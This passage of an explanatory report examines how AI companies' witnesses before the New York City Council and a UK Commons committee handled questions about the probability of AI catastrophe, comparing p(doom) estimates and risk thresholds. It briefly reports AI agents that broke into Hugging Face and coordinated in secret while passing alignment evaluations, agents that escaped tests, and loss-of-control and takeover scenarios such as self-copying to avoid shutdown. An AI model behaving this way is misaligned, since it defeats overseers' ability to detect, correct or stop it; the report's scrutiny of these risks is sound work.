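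This works only for the percentages Dwyer picked. Ng's hypothetical calculation for the Senate came to one in ten million, and someone who believed it would have no reason to stop training anything. To know whether the risk is above the level OpenAI would accept, the Council needs at least a rough idea of both, and Dwyer gave neither. Her own standard implies a probability, because even an extremely strong case could be wrong, and she did not say how large a chance of error OpenAI would tolerate.

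OpenAI trains some of the most capable models in the world, so if it follows the rule Dwyer described, it must believe it has an extremely strong case for each of them. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Menin could have asked for the safety case for OpenAI's latest model. Outside experts could check it for flaws, which they cannot do with a percentage given from memory.

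Dwyer's second answer was much weaker. She first said the exact percentage did not matter because all three were far too high, but by the end she was saying it did not matter because OpenAI was committed to safety. The Council can learn very little about the danger from even a sincere commitment, since a company can be entirely committed to safety and still not know how to achieve it.

Dwyer said that she did not know the real figure, then named figures from 1% to 20% to say that she would reject all of them. Reporting that range as OpenAI's estimate of the risk would also be a mistake.

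Cahill's reply is harder to judge because the judgment depends on whether Meta has a framework that produces a probability of catastrophe. If it does, he had come without it, and the Council could have had it the next day by asking. If it doesn't, his answer made it sound as if Meta had a framework that he hadn't brought.

### What the question left open

Menin's question had most of the problems that come with asking for "the probability" of the worst case. It did not name an event, and people imagine different worst cases depending on their jobs. Chen's list of city officials due to attend included the head of the city's cyber command, the commissioner who handles consumer protection and a senior emergency manager. AI agents had recently broken into the systems of several federal agencies, so a cybersecurity official could reasonably have taken "worst case" to mean an attack that shuts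 down the hospitals, while Coxon would have thought of extinction.

Journalists differed on what Menin meant. Clark (2026), in *'I don't know'*, a newsletter on New York politics, promised readers the companies' answers about the chances that their products "will kill us all".

| Whose description | How they put it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menin | The risk "in the worst case catastrophic scenario" | Anything from a very bad accident to extinction |
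| Dwyer | The chance "that something catastrophic will go wrong" | Much the same, though she went on to talk about human control |
| Clark | The chances that the companies' products "will kill us all" | Extinction, and only from these companies' products |
| NewsRadio 560 WHYN | The risk of "a catastrophic AI failure" | Malfunctions of any kind, and perhaps not deliberate misuse |

These are different questions. A chatbot that explains to a terrorist how to make a pathogen may be working as its developer built it, so an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure could leave out the resulting attack. Clark's version includes the attack only if it kills everyone.

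Dwyer's claim that a 1% risk is not remotely acceptable also depends on the event. It makes sense if she was thinking of extinction or a permanent loss of control. It is much less obvious if "catastrophic" includes a week without electricity, since cities already live with a 1% yearly chance of some serious disasters, such as a major flood, because preventing them completely would cost too much.

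"Quantify the risk" is also ambiguous because risk analysts often treat risk as a combination of how likely something is and how much harm it would do. Read literally, a request to quantify the risk in the worst case could be a request for the amount of harm, and "about eight billion deaths" would be a correct but useless answer. Dwyer took the request to be about probability, and Menin did not correct her.

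Menin did not specify a time period, so a witness could have been thinking of the next model release or the rest of the century. She also did not say what to assume about regulation, an odd omission with ten bills under consideration. The Council might have learned more by asking how much the lead bill would reduce the risk. For extinction, the answer might well be "hardly at all", since, as Izaguirre observed, AI crosses state and national borders and local governments have limited power over it.

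Menin was clearer about whose systems she meant. She said "AI", which covers every developer's systems, though a witness answering for one company might have thought only of its own products.

All this makes the witnesses' difficulty understandable but only partly excuses them. A council member who asks an expert a loose question is inviting the expert to make it more precise. Any of the witnesses could have named an event and a date and given a rough range. They could also have said that their company had no agreed estimate, which would have been informative.

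Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked the same four companies which guardrail they would oppose most strongly if the city imposed it, and why, according to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026). A policy official can answer that from her own work without estimating a probability, since she knows which bills her company has opposed. But the press release also explains that the question is meant to identify the guardrail lawmakers should pursue, so a company that anticipates this has a strong reason to name a guardrail it doesn't mind.

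### What the former employees said

The three former employees were more forthcoming about the danger, but they described three different events, so their statements are not competing answers to Menin.

Coxon said that "on the current path", loss of control was "more likely than not". He was not referring to extinction, and he did not name a year. He thought more transparency and better safeguards would improve the odds.

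He said he was worried that the companies still think like startups, which move fast and fix things later, and that this is fine for a photo-sharing app. Towards the end of his time at Anthropic, he was trying to "automate" himself. AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and he said "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A council member can be worried by this without accepting his probability, and can ask the companies whether it is true.

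Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Gioino and Stan both attribute the figure to him when they introduce his testimony, but they don't say he gave it to the Council, so he may have stated it elsewhere. Neither attaches a date or a condition to it. The figure is not very far from Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover.

Turner's estimate for an AI takeover and Coxon's for a loss of control could agree completely, because a takeover is only one form that a loss of control could take. For instance, an AI system might copy itself across the internet so widely that nobody can ever shut it down, and still not govern anyone. If Coxon's "more likely than not" means 55%, and 60% of such cases end in a takeover, the chance of a takeover is 0.55 × 0.6, or 33%, which is Turner's figure. If a third of takeovers killed everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would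 be 11%.

Turner mostly told the Council about how Google makes decisions. He left Google DeepMind in June, after the company signed a deal with the Pentagon that, he said, had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before they had finished their review. This is one man's account of one contract and doesn't bear directly on the probability of a takeover, but it suggests why a council might want something firmer than a company's commitment to safety, which was all Dwyer's second answer offered.

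Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies' ability "to even notice misalignment problems is already quite poor" and that he expected it to get much worse soon. Misalignment means that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. He compared the field to psychology rather than engineering, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. A company might therefore think it had solved the problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

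His example was the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He said they had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but still coordinated in secret, and that "it took days for OpenAI to find out."

Kokotajlo's testimony gives no probability of any disaster, but it may be the most relevant to Menin's question because it affects how far she could have trusted a number if a company had given her one. For example, a developer might think there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned, and test it. If the test never fails an aligned model and catches nine out of ten misaligned ones, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If the test catches only three out of ten, a pass lowers it to 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%. A developer that believes it has the better test but has the worse one will, in good faith, report less than a sixth of the true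 risk.

One incident at one company cannot establish how good the tests are in general, but it still poses a problem for Dwyer's standard. She wanted an extremely strong case that people can keep a model under control, and such a case would include evaluations like those Kokotajlo described.

Kokotajlo also addressed the argument that had dominated the 2025 Senate hearing, that America must not fall behind China. He told the Council that the country should stop its own companies from risking people's lives, even if China might later do the same. This will probably persuade someone who thinks the risk is one in three, but not someone who thinks it is tiny.

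### SpaceXAI appears, and the bills wait

SpaceXAI eventually testified on 16 October, when Menin and the Committee on Technology questioned Gabriela Castillo Madrid, the company's senior manager of global government affairs. According to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*, Menin said that getting the company there had taken a subpoena and the threat of further legal action, and that its testimony was "simply unacceptable".

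BKReader's account of this second hearing contains no probability of catastrophe. Most of the questions were about Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Menin showed that the chatbot could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds, and Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into the incident. Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament, testified about her legal dispute with the company over explicit images of her that she says Grok generated.

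The number that came out of the hearing was a count of staff. Devin Kim, who says SpaceXAI fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, testified that only three of its 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations. That ratio doesn't directly measure the chance of extinction, and a company with thirty safety staff might be no safer if nobody knows how to control the technology. But the Council can check the figure against the company's records, and SpaceXAI can disprove it if it is wrong, while nobody could check or disprove a probability from Castillo Madrid in that way.

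The public had 72 hours after the 5 October hearing to submit written testimony. As of 20 October, the Council was still considering Menin's bill to give whistleblowers a share of fines, and a separate measure from Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams to ban unauthorised AI-generated depictions of elected officials. The Committee on Technology planned further correspondence as it continued to examine how the companies handle safety, and could use it to ask Menin's question again in writing.

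## House of Commons, October and November 2026: who decides what risk is acceptable

Eight days after testifying to the New York council, Daniel Kokotajlo told a committee of British MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". Koopman (2026) reported the remark for City AM, a London newspaper, in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. Kokotajlo was describing how much danger the companies are willing to accept, whereas Menin had asked how much danger there is. The MPs also considered tolerance, and in November they concluded that the Government should decide what risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for that decision.

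### The session of 13 October

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the official schedule for the day, lists three panels starting an hour apart. Kokotajlo sat on the first with Steven Adler, who had also worked at OpenAI, and two other researchers, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. On the second, Lord Booth-Smith spoke for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. The last panel had two senior civil servants and the director of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

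This order let MPs hear an allegation from a former employee and put it to the company minutes later. Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, though he acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. If any of the unpublished forecasts dealt with loss of control, MPs would learn more from reading them than from asking a policy director for a percentage.

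The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own account of the session the next day, as *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The account includes no request for a probability of extinction, no figure from any of the four companies, and none of their individual answers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said only that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". A short news item could easily have omitted a passing question, so this one doesn't show that the companies refused to give a number.

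The committee announced the closest questions on record three weeks earlier, when it invited the companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) suggests asking whether developers should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including "evidence that human control may be failing".

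A company can answer both questions without estimating anything, which suited the witnesses, since at least three of the four worked in policy. The second question might also help MPs understand the danger better than asking for a number would, because a developer that has to report every sign of failing control gives outsiders evidence for their own estimates.

### The five per cent remark

One percentage did come out of the session, at third hand. According to City AM's one-line search description of Koopman's article, a former OpenAI researcher told the committee about someone at Anthropic who "considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity". The description names neither person, but the researcher could be Kokotajlo or Adler, or Irving, who worked at OpenAI earlier in his career.

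The sentence has lost a word, so it is unclear what the employee considered a five per cent chance to be. The employee may have estimated the chance at 5%, or may have considered a 5% chance acceptable, which would fit an article about reckless companies. These are different claims, because someone who estimates 5% might be horrified by it, and someone who would accept 5% might think the real chance is far smaller.

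The event is vague too. An AI system could plot against humanity and fail. If one plot in five led to a permanent loss of control, and half of those cases killed everyone, the chance of extinction by this route would be 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%. In that case, a journalist who kept the 5% but shortened "plotting against humanity" to "wiping out humanity" would overstate the risk of extinction tenfold. It is also unclear from the line whether the 5% covers one model or every model that anyone will ever build.

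Something similar had already happened to another Anthropic employee's figure in September. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* gave it as a greater than 10% chance that AI "could pose a species-ending risk within 10 years". Read literally, that is the chance of a risk. If there is a 10% chance that AI poses a risk of extinction, and that risk is itself 10%, the chance of extinction is only 1%. Hubinger presumably didn't mean this, but a minister who wanted to play down his figure could accurately quote AJ Bell's version.

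The two employees were probably talking about different things, so their figures may not be comparable. If one person held both views about the same systems over the same period, at least half of the extinction risk would have to arise without any plotting by AI, perhaps from people using it as a weapon.

Anthropic has also rated a related risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025. It describes the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers. His figure of over 10% doesn't contradict that judgment, because it covers a decade in which developers will build much more capable systems.

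An MP could fairly ask Booth-Smith whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and whether Anthropic would use the same words about its latest model. These questions are much narrower than asking for a probability of extinction, and the company's staff have already done some of the work needed to answer them.

### The November report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its conclusions on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds".

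A government has to define the harms before it can sensibly set risk thresholds. Defining the harms means saying which outcomes it is worried about, such as a day without card payments or the death of every human being. A risk threshold is the chance of a given harm above which the government will not let a developer proceed.

An MP had already put a version of this question to ministers in January, asking whether the Government had defined a level of dangerous capability in AI models, for instance in chemical or biological weapons, that would trigger action. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that his department was responsible for promoting responsible AI innovation, and described setting thresholds for weapons as a shared responsibility. Ten months later the committee still considered the definitions missing.

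The committee says decisions about the risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. At present much depends on the companies' goodwill, as the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when a company's assessment differs from the public one. AJ Bell, citing the Financial Times, reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

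The institute might put the chance of some catastrophe at 3% and the developer might put it at 0.5%, while everyone agrees that 1% is the most anyone should accept. Without a legal power to stop the release, the developer could go ahead based on its own estimate.

There is a good case for taking the decision away from developers. Freese (2026) observes in a short blog post, *The Threshold Problem*, that whoever sets the threshold may have billions invested in continuing development, while other people have to live with the consequences. An elected government also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the economic growth, but voters can at least remove a government.

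Parliament, like the New York council, has little power over a danger that crosses borders. The committee acknowledges that most of the firms building the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British definition of acceptable extinction risk would therefore mainly be a position for international negotiations. The committee partly addresses this by recommending an international convention on AI safety, and it has called for evidence on how Britain could help secure one during its 2027 G20 presidency.

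The report's title also suggests its priorities. The committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity, which at the top end would make the economy £400 billion larger after ten years. The report's summary gives no probability for any of the dangers. Much of the argument for safety is that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it. That is a good reason to prevent scandals but a weaker reason to prevent extinction, because a system could kill people who still trusted it.

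### Whether a limit needs an estimate

Estimating a risk is different from deciding whether it is acceptable. New evidence can show that an estimate is too high or too low, while the decision depends on what people value and what they expect to gain. A government needs both, as shown by the example of four imaginary ministers who each have to decide whether to allow the release of a model.

| | Thinks the risk is 0.5% | Thinks the risk is 3% |
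|---|---|---|
| Would accept up to 1% | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Would accept up to 5% | Allows it | Allows it |

The two ministers in the right-hand column agree completely about the danger but vote differently, so more research on AI would not settle their disagreement.

A government can set a limit on acceptable risk without knowing the actual risk. The committee's most optimistic figure for the benefits is an economy £400 billion larger after ten years. If the gains build steadily, they add up to roughly £2 trillion of extra output over the decade. If ministers value each life at £2 million, close to the figure British transport planners use when deciding whether a safer junction is worth building, the lives of Britain's 69 million people come to £138 trillion. On these assumptions, the gains would justify a risk of killing everyone in Britain only if that risk were below 2/138, or about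 1.4%.

Most people would probably reject the answer, as Dwyer did when she told the New York council that even 1% was not remotely acceptable. The calculation leaves out everyone outside Britain and everyone who would never be born. A minister who counted future generations at close to full value would arrive at a limit very close to zero. But these objections are moral, and AI researchers have no special authority on moral questions, which is the best argument for the committee's view that the Government should decide.

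To apply the limit, however, the Government has to know at least whether the risk is above or below it. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before the October session, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. Almost any limit a government might set would fall between Ng's hypothetical one in ten million and Krueger's "higher than 50%".

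A government can decide what risk is acceptable without knowing what the risk is, but it probably won't decide well. A sensible limit depends partly on the risk itself, and particularly on how easily developers could reduce it. If a month of extra testing would halve the chance of a catastrophe, a government might reasonably call even a very small risk unacceptable until the developer has done the testing. The choice is much harder if only a ban would reduce the risk.

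Without an estimate, regulators could require the developer to prove that the risk is below the limit, as nuclear regulators do with reactors. The committee leans towards this approach and lists the absence of safety evidence before release as its fifth gap. Regulators could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, which evaluators can test directly, as the MP's question in January assumed. The official who picks the capability would still be deciding how much risk to accept, but without stating a percentage.

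### The Government's reply so far

Before the October session, Narayan (2026), by then minister for artificial intelligence, wrote to Byrne that the Government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* on 8 October that the Government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Five days later, according to Byrne, senior officials admitted to the committee that the Government had not decided how or when to act.

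The Government will probably respond formally to the November report in the new year. It has two months to reply to an earlier parliamentary report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), and the same period for the November report would end in mid-January 2027.

The closest thing to a reply came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took questions from MPs including Byrne. Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Byrne was pleased, and said they echoed many of the principles in his committee's report. The second and third correspond closely to gaps the report had identified, but none of the four fills the first gap. Burnham said that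 humans have to remain in control, but no developer can reduce the chance of losing control to zero, and he did not say how large a chance he would accept.

Burnham also read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. Its experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Someone who put the chance of that at 10% or at 60% could agree with this statement. The only statistic Burnham gave was about past events. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

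Byrne has since been trying to get better evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but passages in the published report were blacked out. Anthropic told Byrne that those passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Byrne replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that this reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. That is a little harsh, because helping rivals go faster could itself be dangerous, but this danger is a poor reason to keep the passages from MPs who have offered to read them in confidence. Byrne wrote that his committee needed evidence that would let it "judge the risks faced by our country and constituents", and asked for the full report by 11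 December.

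## Figures given by company leaders outside hearings, and why witnesses do not repeat them

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. A year later Logan Graham spoke for Anthropic to the Council in New York and gave no figure. Other current and former heads of AI companies have also given numerical estimates of the danger in interviews and podcasts, but lawmakers have had to get them from the press.

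### What the leaders have said

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports Amodei's 25% alongside an estimate of up to 20% from Elon Musk. Neither figure has a deadline. Amodei's is the chance of things going "really, really badly", which presumably includes extinction but could also include a dictatorship that runs on AI. On a podcast in 2023, he gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong at civilisation scale. Because 25% was the top of that range, the later figure does not by itself show that his estimate has risen. Musk's wording is narrower. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in early 2025 that the chance of "annihilation" was only 20%.

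The most quoted figure is Hinton's. After he spoke on BBC radio in December 2024, newspapers reported a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. Axios later reported the same range for extinction without the deadline, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied it to "AI-driven catastrophe", a much broader category.

Two founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, have been more guarded. In a written interview for LessWrong in 2011, Shane Legg put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Demis Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no p(doom), because a figure would imply precision that nobody has. He still thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

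Altman has described the risk without giving a number, and for some years his statements grew more optimistic. The Obsolete Newsletter, an AI industry publication that compiled executives' statements in December 2024, quotes him as predicting in June 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", with some great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, that implies a probability above 50%, though he may have been joking. By November 2023 he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." More recently he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which is compatible with almost any probability.

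| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline or assumption | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | Logan Bartlett's podcast, 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Interview with Axios, 2025 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | 20% | "Annihilation" | None | Joe Rogan's podcast, 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 10–20% | Extinction | Within 30 years | BBC radio, December 2024 |
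| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5%, or 50% | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | LessWrong, 2011 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | X, September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | None | Catastrophe of an unspecified kind | None | Lex Fridman's podcast, 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | None | Extinction, which he did not expect | None | Interview, November 2023 |

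Only Hinton and Hubinger gave figures for extinction by a specific date, so theirs are the easiest to compare. Both figures could be right if most of the risk falls in the first decade, as it might if superintelligence arrives then. For example, a risk of 11% over ten years and 15% over thirty would fit both. A constant risk of 10% per decade would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years, which is above Hinton's range.

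Amodei and Hubinger described different events, so one person could hold both views, but only by thinking that extinction within ten years accounts for more than 40% of the chance that things go really badly. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Amodei thinks this.

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, told an interviewer that any guess was a wild one, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. A committee could turn this comparison into an upper limit by also asking him how likely a nuclear holocaust is.

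### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Hubinger's figure became famous because of the week he gave it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

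Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* reproduces a post by Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and then, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

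Hubinger also stressed that current models posed little risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors until one is superintelligent. Newport, a computer scientist, thought Hubinger meant hacking agents like those that had escaped from tests that summer, and argued that the companies could simply stop building them. Doing so would be sensible in any case, but it would not remove the risk Hubinger described.

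A second Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said in his own post that he was not writing on behalf of his employer. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the policy staff companies send to hearings may be less concerned than the leaders they work for.

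Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. About 6.1 million people saw Jan Leike's similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg argues that Americans were readier to listen to Coxon because they had since turned against the industry over data centres and electricity bills. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as a false one, so lawmakers cannot judge the size of the risk from the size of Coxon's audience.

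Experts disagreed about the risk of extinction. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the whole thing a doom loop. Gary Marcus, who had pressed Altman about his fears in the Senate in 2023, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone.

### Candour or marketing

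Many people assumed that Anthropic was advertising. It was weeks away from first selling shares to the public, at a valuation of perhaps $2 trillion, and saying that a technology could end the world makes it sound powerful and worth owning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave some support to this suspicion in his newsletter, Interconnects, noting that the Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready before Coxon posted and that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert called this opportunistic media coordination, but he also thought that Coxon was sincere and that nobody involved knew how widely the post would spread.

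Coxon's finances support that. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A Fortune commentator (2026) thought this protected him from the charge of profiting. This is true only of Anthropic, because he still owned shares in OpenAI, though he had attacked OpenAI in the same post.

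Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so it is harder to rule out marketing as his motive. But an advertisement would be unlikely to tell investors that the company had no plan for controlling its future products. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, responded in a way a marketing department would not have wanted, by demanding that Anthropic's share sale be put on hold while someone investigated the claims.

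The Obsolete Newsletter makes a broader argument against the marketing theory. If fear of extinction sold AI, the executives with the most to sell should be spreading it, but they mostly play it down. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. A reader objected that Altman could have talked up the danger while OpenAI needed money and recruits, then dropped the subject once it got in the way of profit. That is possible, and other executives' statements can't rule it out for Altman. But if so, the companies would now have a motive to sound less alarmed than they are.

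Coxon made this accusation in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. He is one witness, he named nobody, and outsiders can't check what he heard.

A sincere forecast can still be wrong, though. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that working at the leading companies distorts people's judgment. He describes a "religious energy" among their staff. He may be right about the atmosphere, but people whose work depends on the danger being small could have distorted judgment too.

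### Why a witness gives no number

Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior researchers, gave a probability, but the company's official reply to Coxon in the same few days did not include that figure or any other. A spokesperson told City AM that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Dwyer told the New York council that the percentage didn't matter, but the companies have otherwise said very little about why their witnesses leave the numbers out. Several explanations are plausible, though some have better evidence than others.

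The simplest explanation is that the company has no number to give. Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when he gave the probability. The Next Web also called his figure a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares, was an obvious place for an official figure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted over 90 pages of risk factors, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters had seen the prospectus a month earlier. Its account in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), quotes several warnings, but the only probability of extinction in the story is Hubinger's. There is good evidence that the public figures are personal, but it is only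 an inference that the companies have no agreed internal figure. Kokotajlo's claim that OpenAI held back some internal forecasts is a reason to be careful with that inference.

A witness with a private estimate may feel that it isn't hers to give. Marks, a scientist, said he was not speaking for Anthropic, and Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, did much the same when she called for the industry to slow down. A policy director at a hearing can't use that disclaimer so easily, because she is there to speak for the company. If she says 10%, it will go on the record as OpenAI's or Google's estimate. Nobody has shown that the custom of disclaiming is why the New York witnesses stayed quiet, but it probably played some part.

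Then there are the lawyers. In an American negligence case, the court may ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Some judges also use a formula from a 1947 decision, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Imagine that a witness puts the chance of a $20 billion cyberattack by her company's model at 1%, and that a further $50 million of testing would prevent it. The expected loss is $200 million, four times the cost of the testing, and if the attack happens the victims' lawyer can do the multiplication in front of a jury. (Extinction itself would leave no one to sue, but a witness who gives a figure for extinction will have trouble refusing one for smaller disasters.)

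There is little evidence that this fear silences witnesses. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was seeking testimony from Anthropic's executives and had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and marketing. The inquiry shows that the legal exposure is real, but it concerns harm to consumers, and the demand for testimony came three weeks after the New York hearing, so it can't explain what anyone said there. Anthropic has also already told investors in its prospectus that its technology might threaten humanity, and a plaintiff could use that statement as evidence that the company foresaw a disaster.

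Anthropic's share sale gave its witnesses a more immediate reason to be cautious. The company filed a confidential draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced it under Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned sale if it gives only a few basic facts. It published the full filing on 26 October. Its witnesses testified in New York and London between those dates. American law lets investors sue over a prospectus that leaves out something important, so if Graham had given a figure of 10% on 5 October, it would have raised the question of why the filing contained no such figure. Hubinger had already created that problem. The website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, one of its senior scientists would be on record contradicting it.

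The dates and the disclosure rules are documented, but their effect on the testimony is inferred. The explanation also covers only some of the witnesses. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), but Google and Meta have sold shares to the public for many years and gave no number either. Amodei also gave the Senate no number in 2023, long before Anthropic planned to list. No rule stops a company from putting a probability in its prospectus.

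There is better evidence that witnesses avoid repeating these figures because they fear headlines. Hubinger's two sentences were reported around the world, mostly without his remark about current models, and Newport's title presented them as a threat to kill billions of people. Axios suggests that people heard something different from what he meant because 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but hardly anyone would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave those odds of a catastrophe.

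*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that "statements by our executives" had drawn criticism from influential political figures and might continue to. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. This shows that the company had considered how its executives' remarks could harm it, which makes this the best supported of the explanations, though it doesn't prove that anyone told Graham to avoid numbers.

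The last reason, which no witness seems to have given, is that a forecast can change the policy on which it depends. If a witness thinks that the risk is 4% if Congress passes a strict law and 20% if it doesn't, and she gives the law an even chance, her overall estimate is 12%. If stating that figure causes alarm that raises the chance of the law to 75%, the risk falls to 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%, and her estimate is no longer correct. A reassuring figure could instead weaken support for the law. Senators of both parties talked about legislation within days of Coxon's post, so the effect is more than theoretical. A careful witness can avoid the problem by giving the 4% and the 20% separately.

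### Whether these reasons excuse the silence

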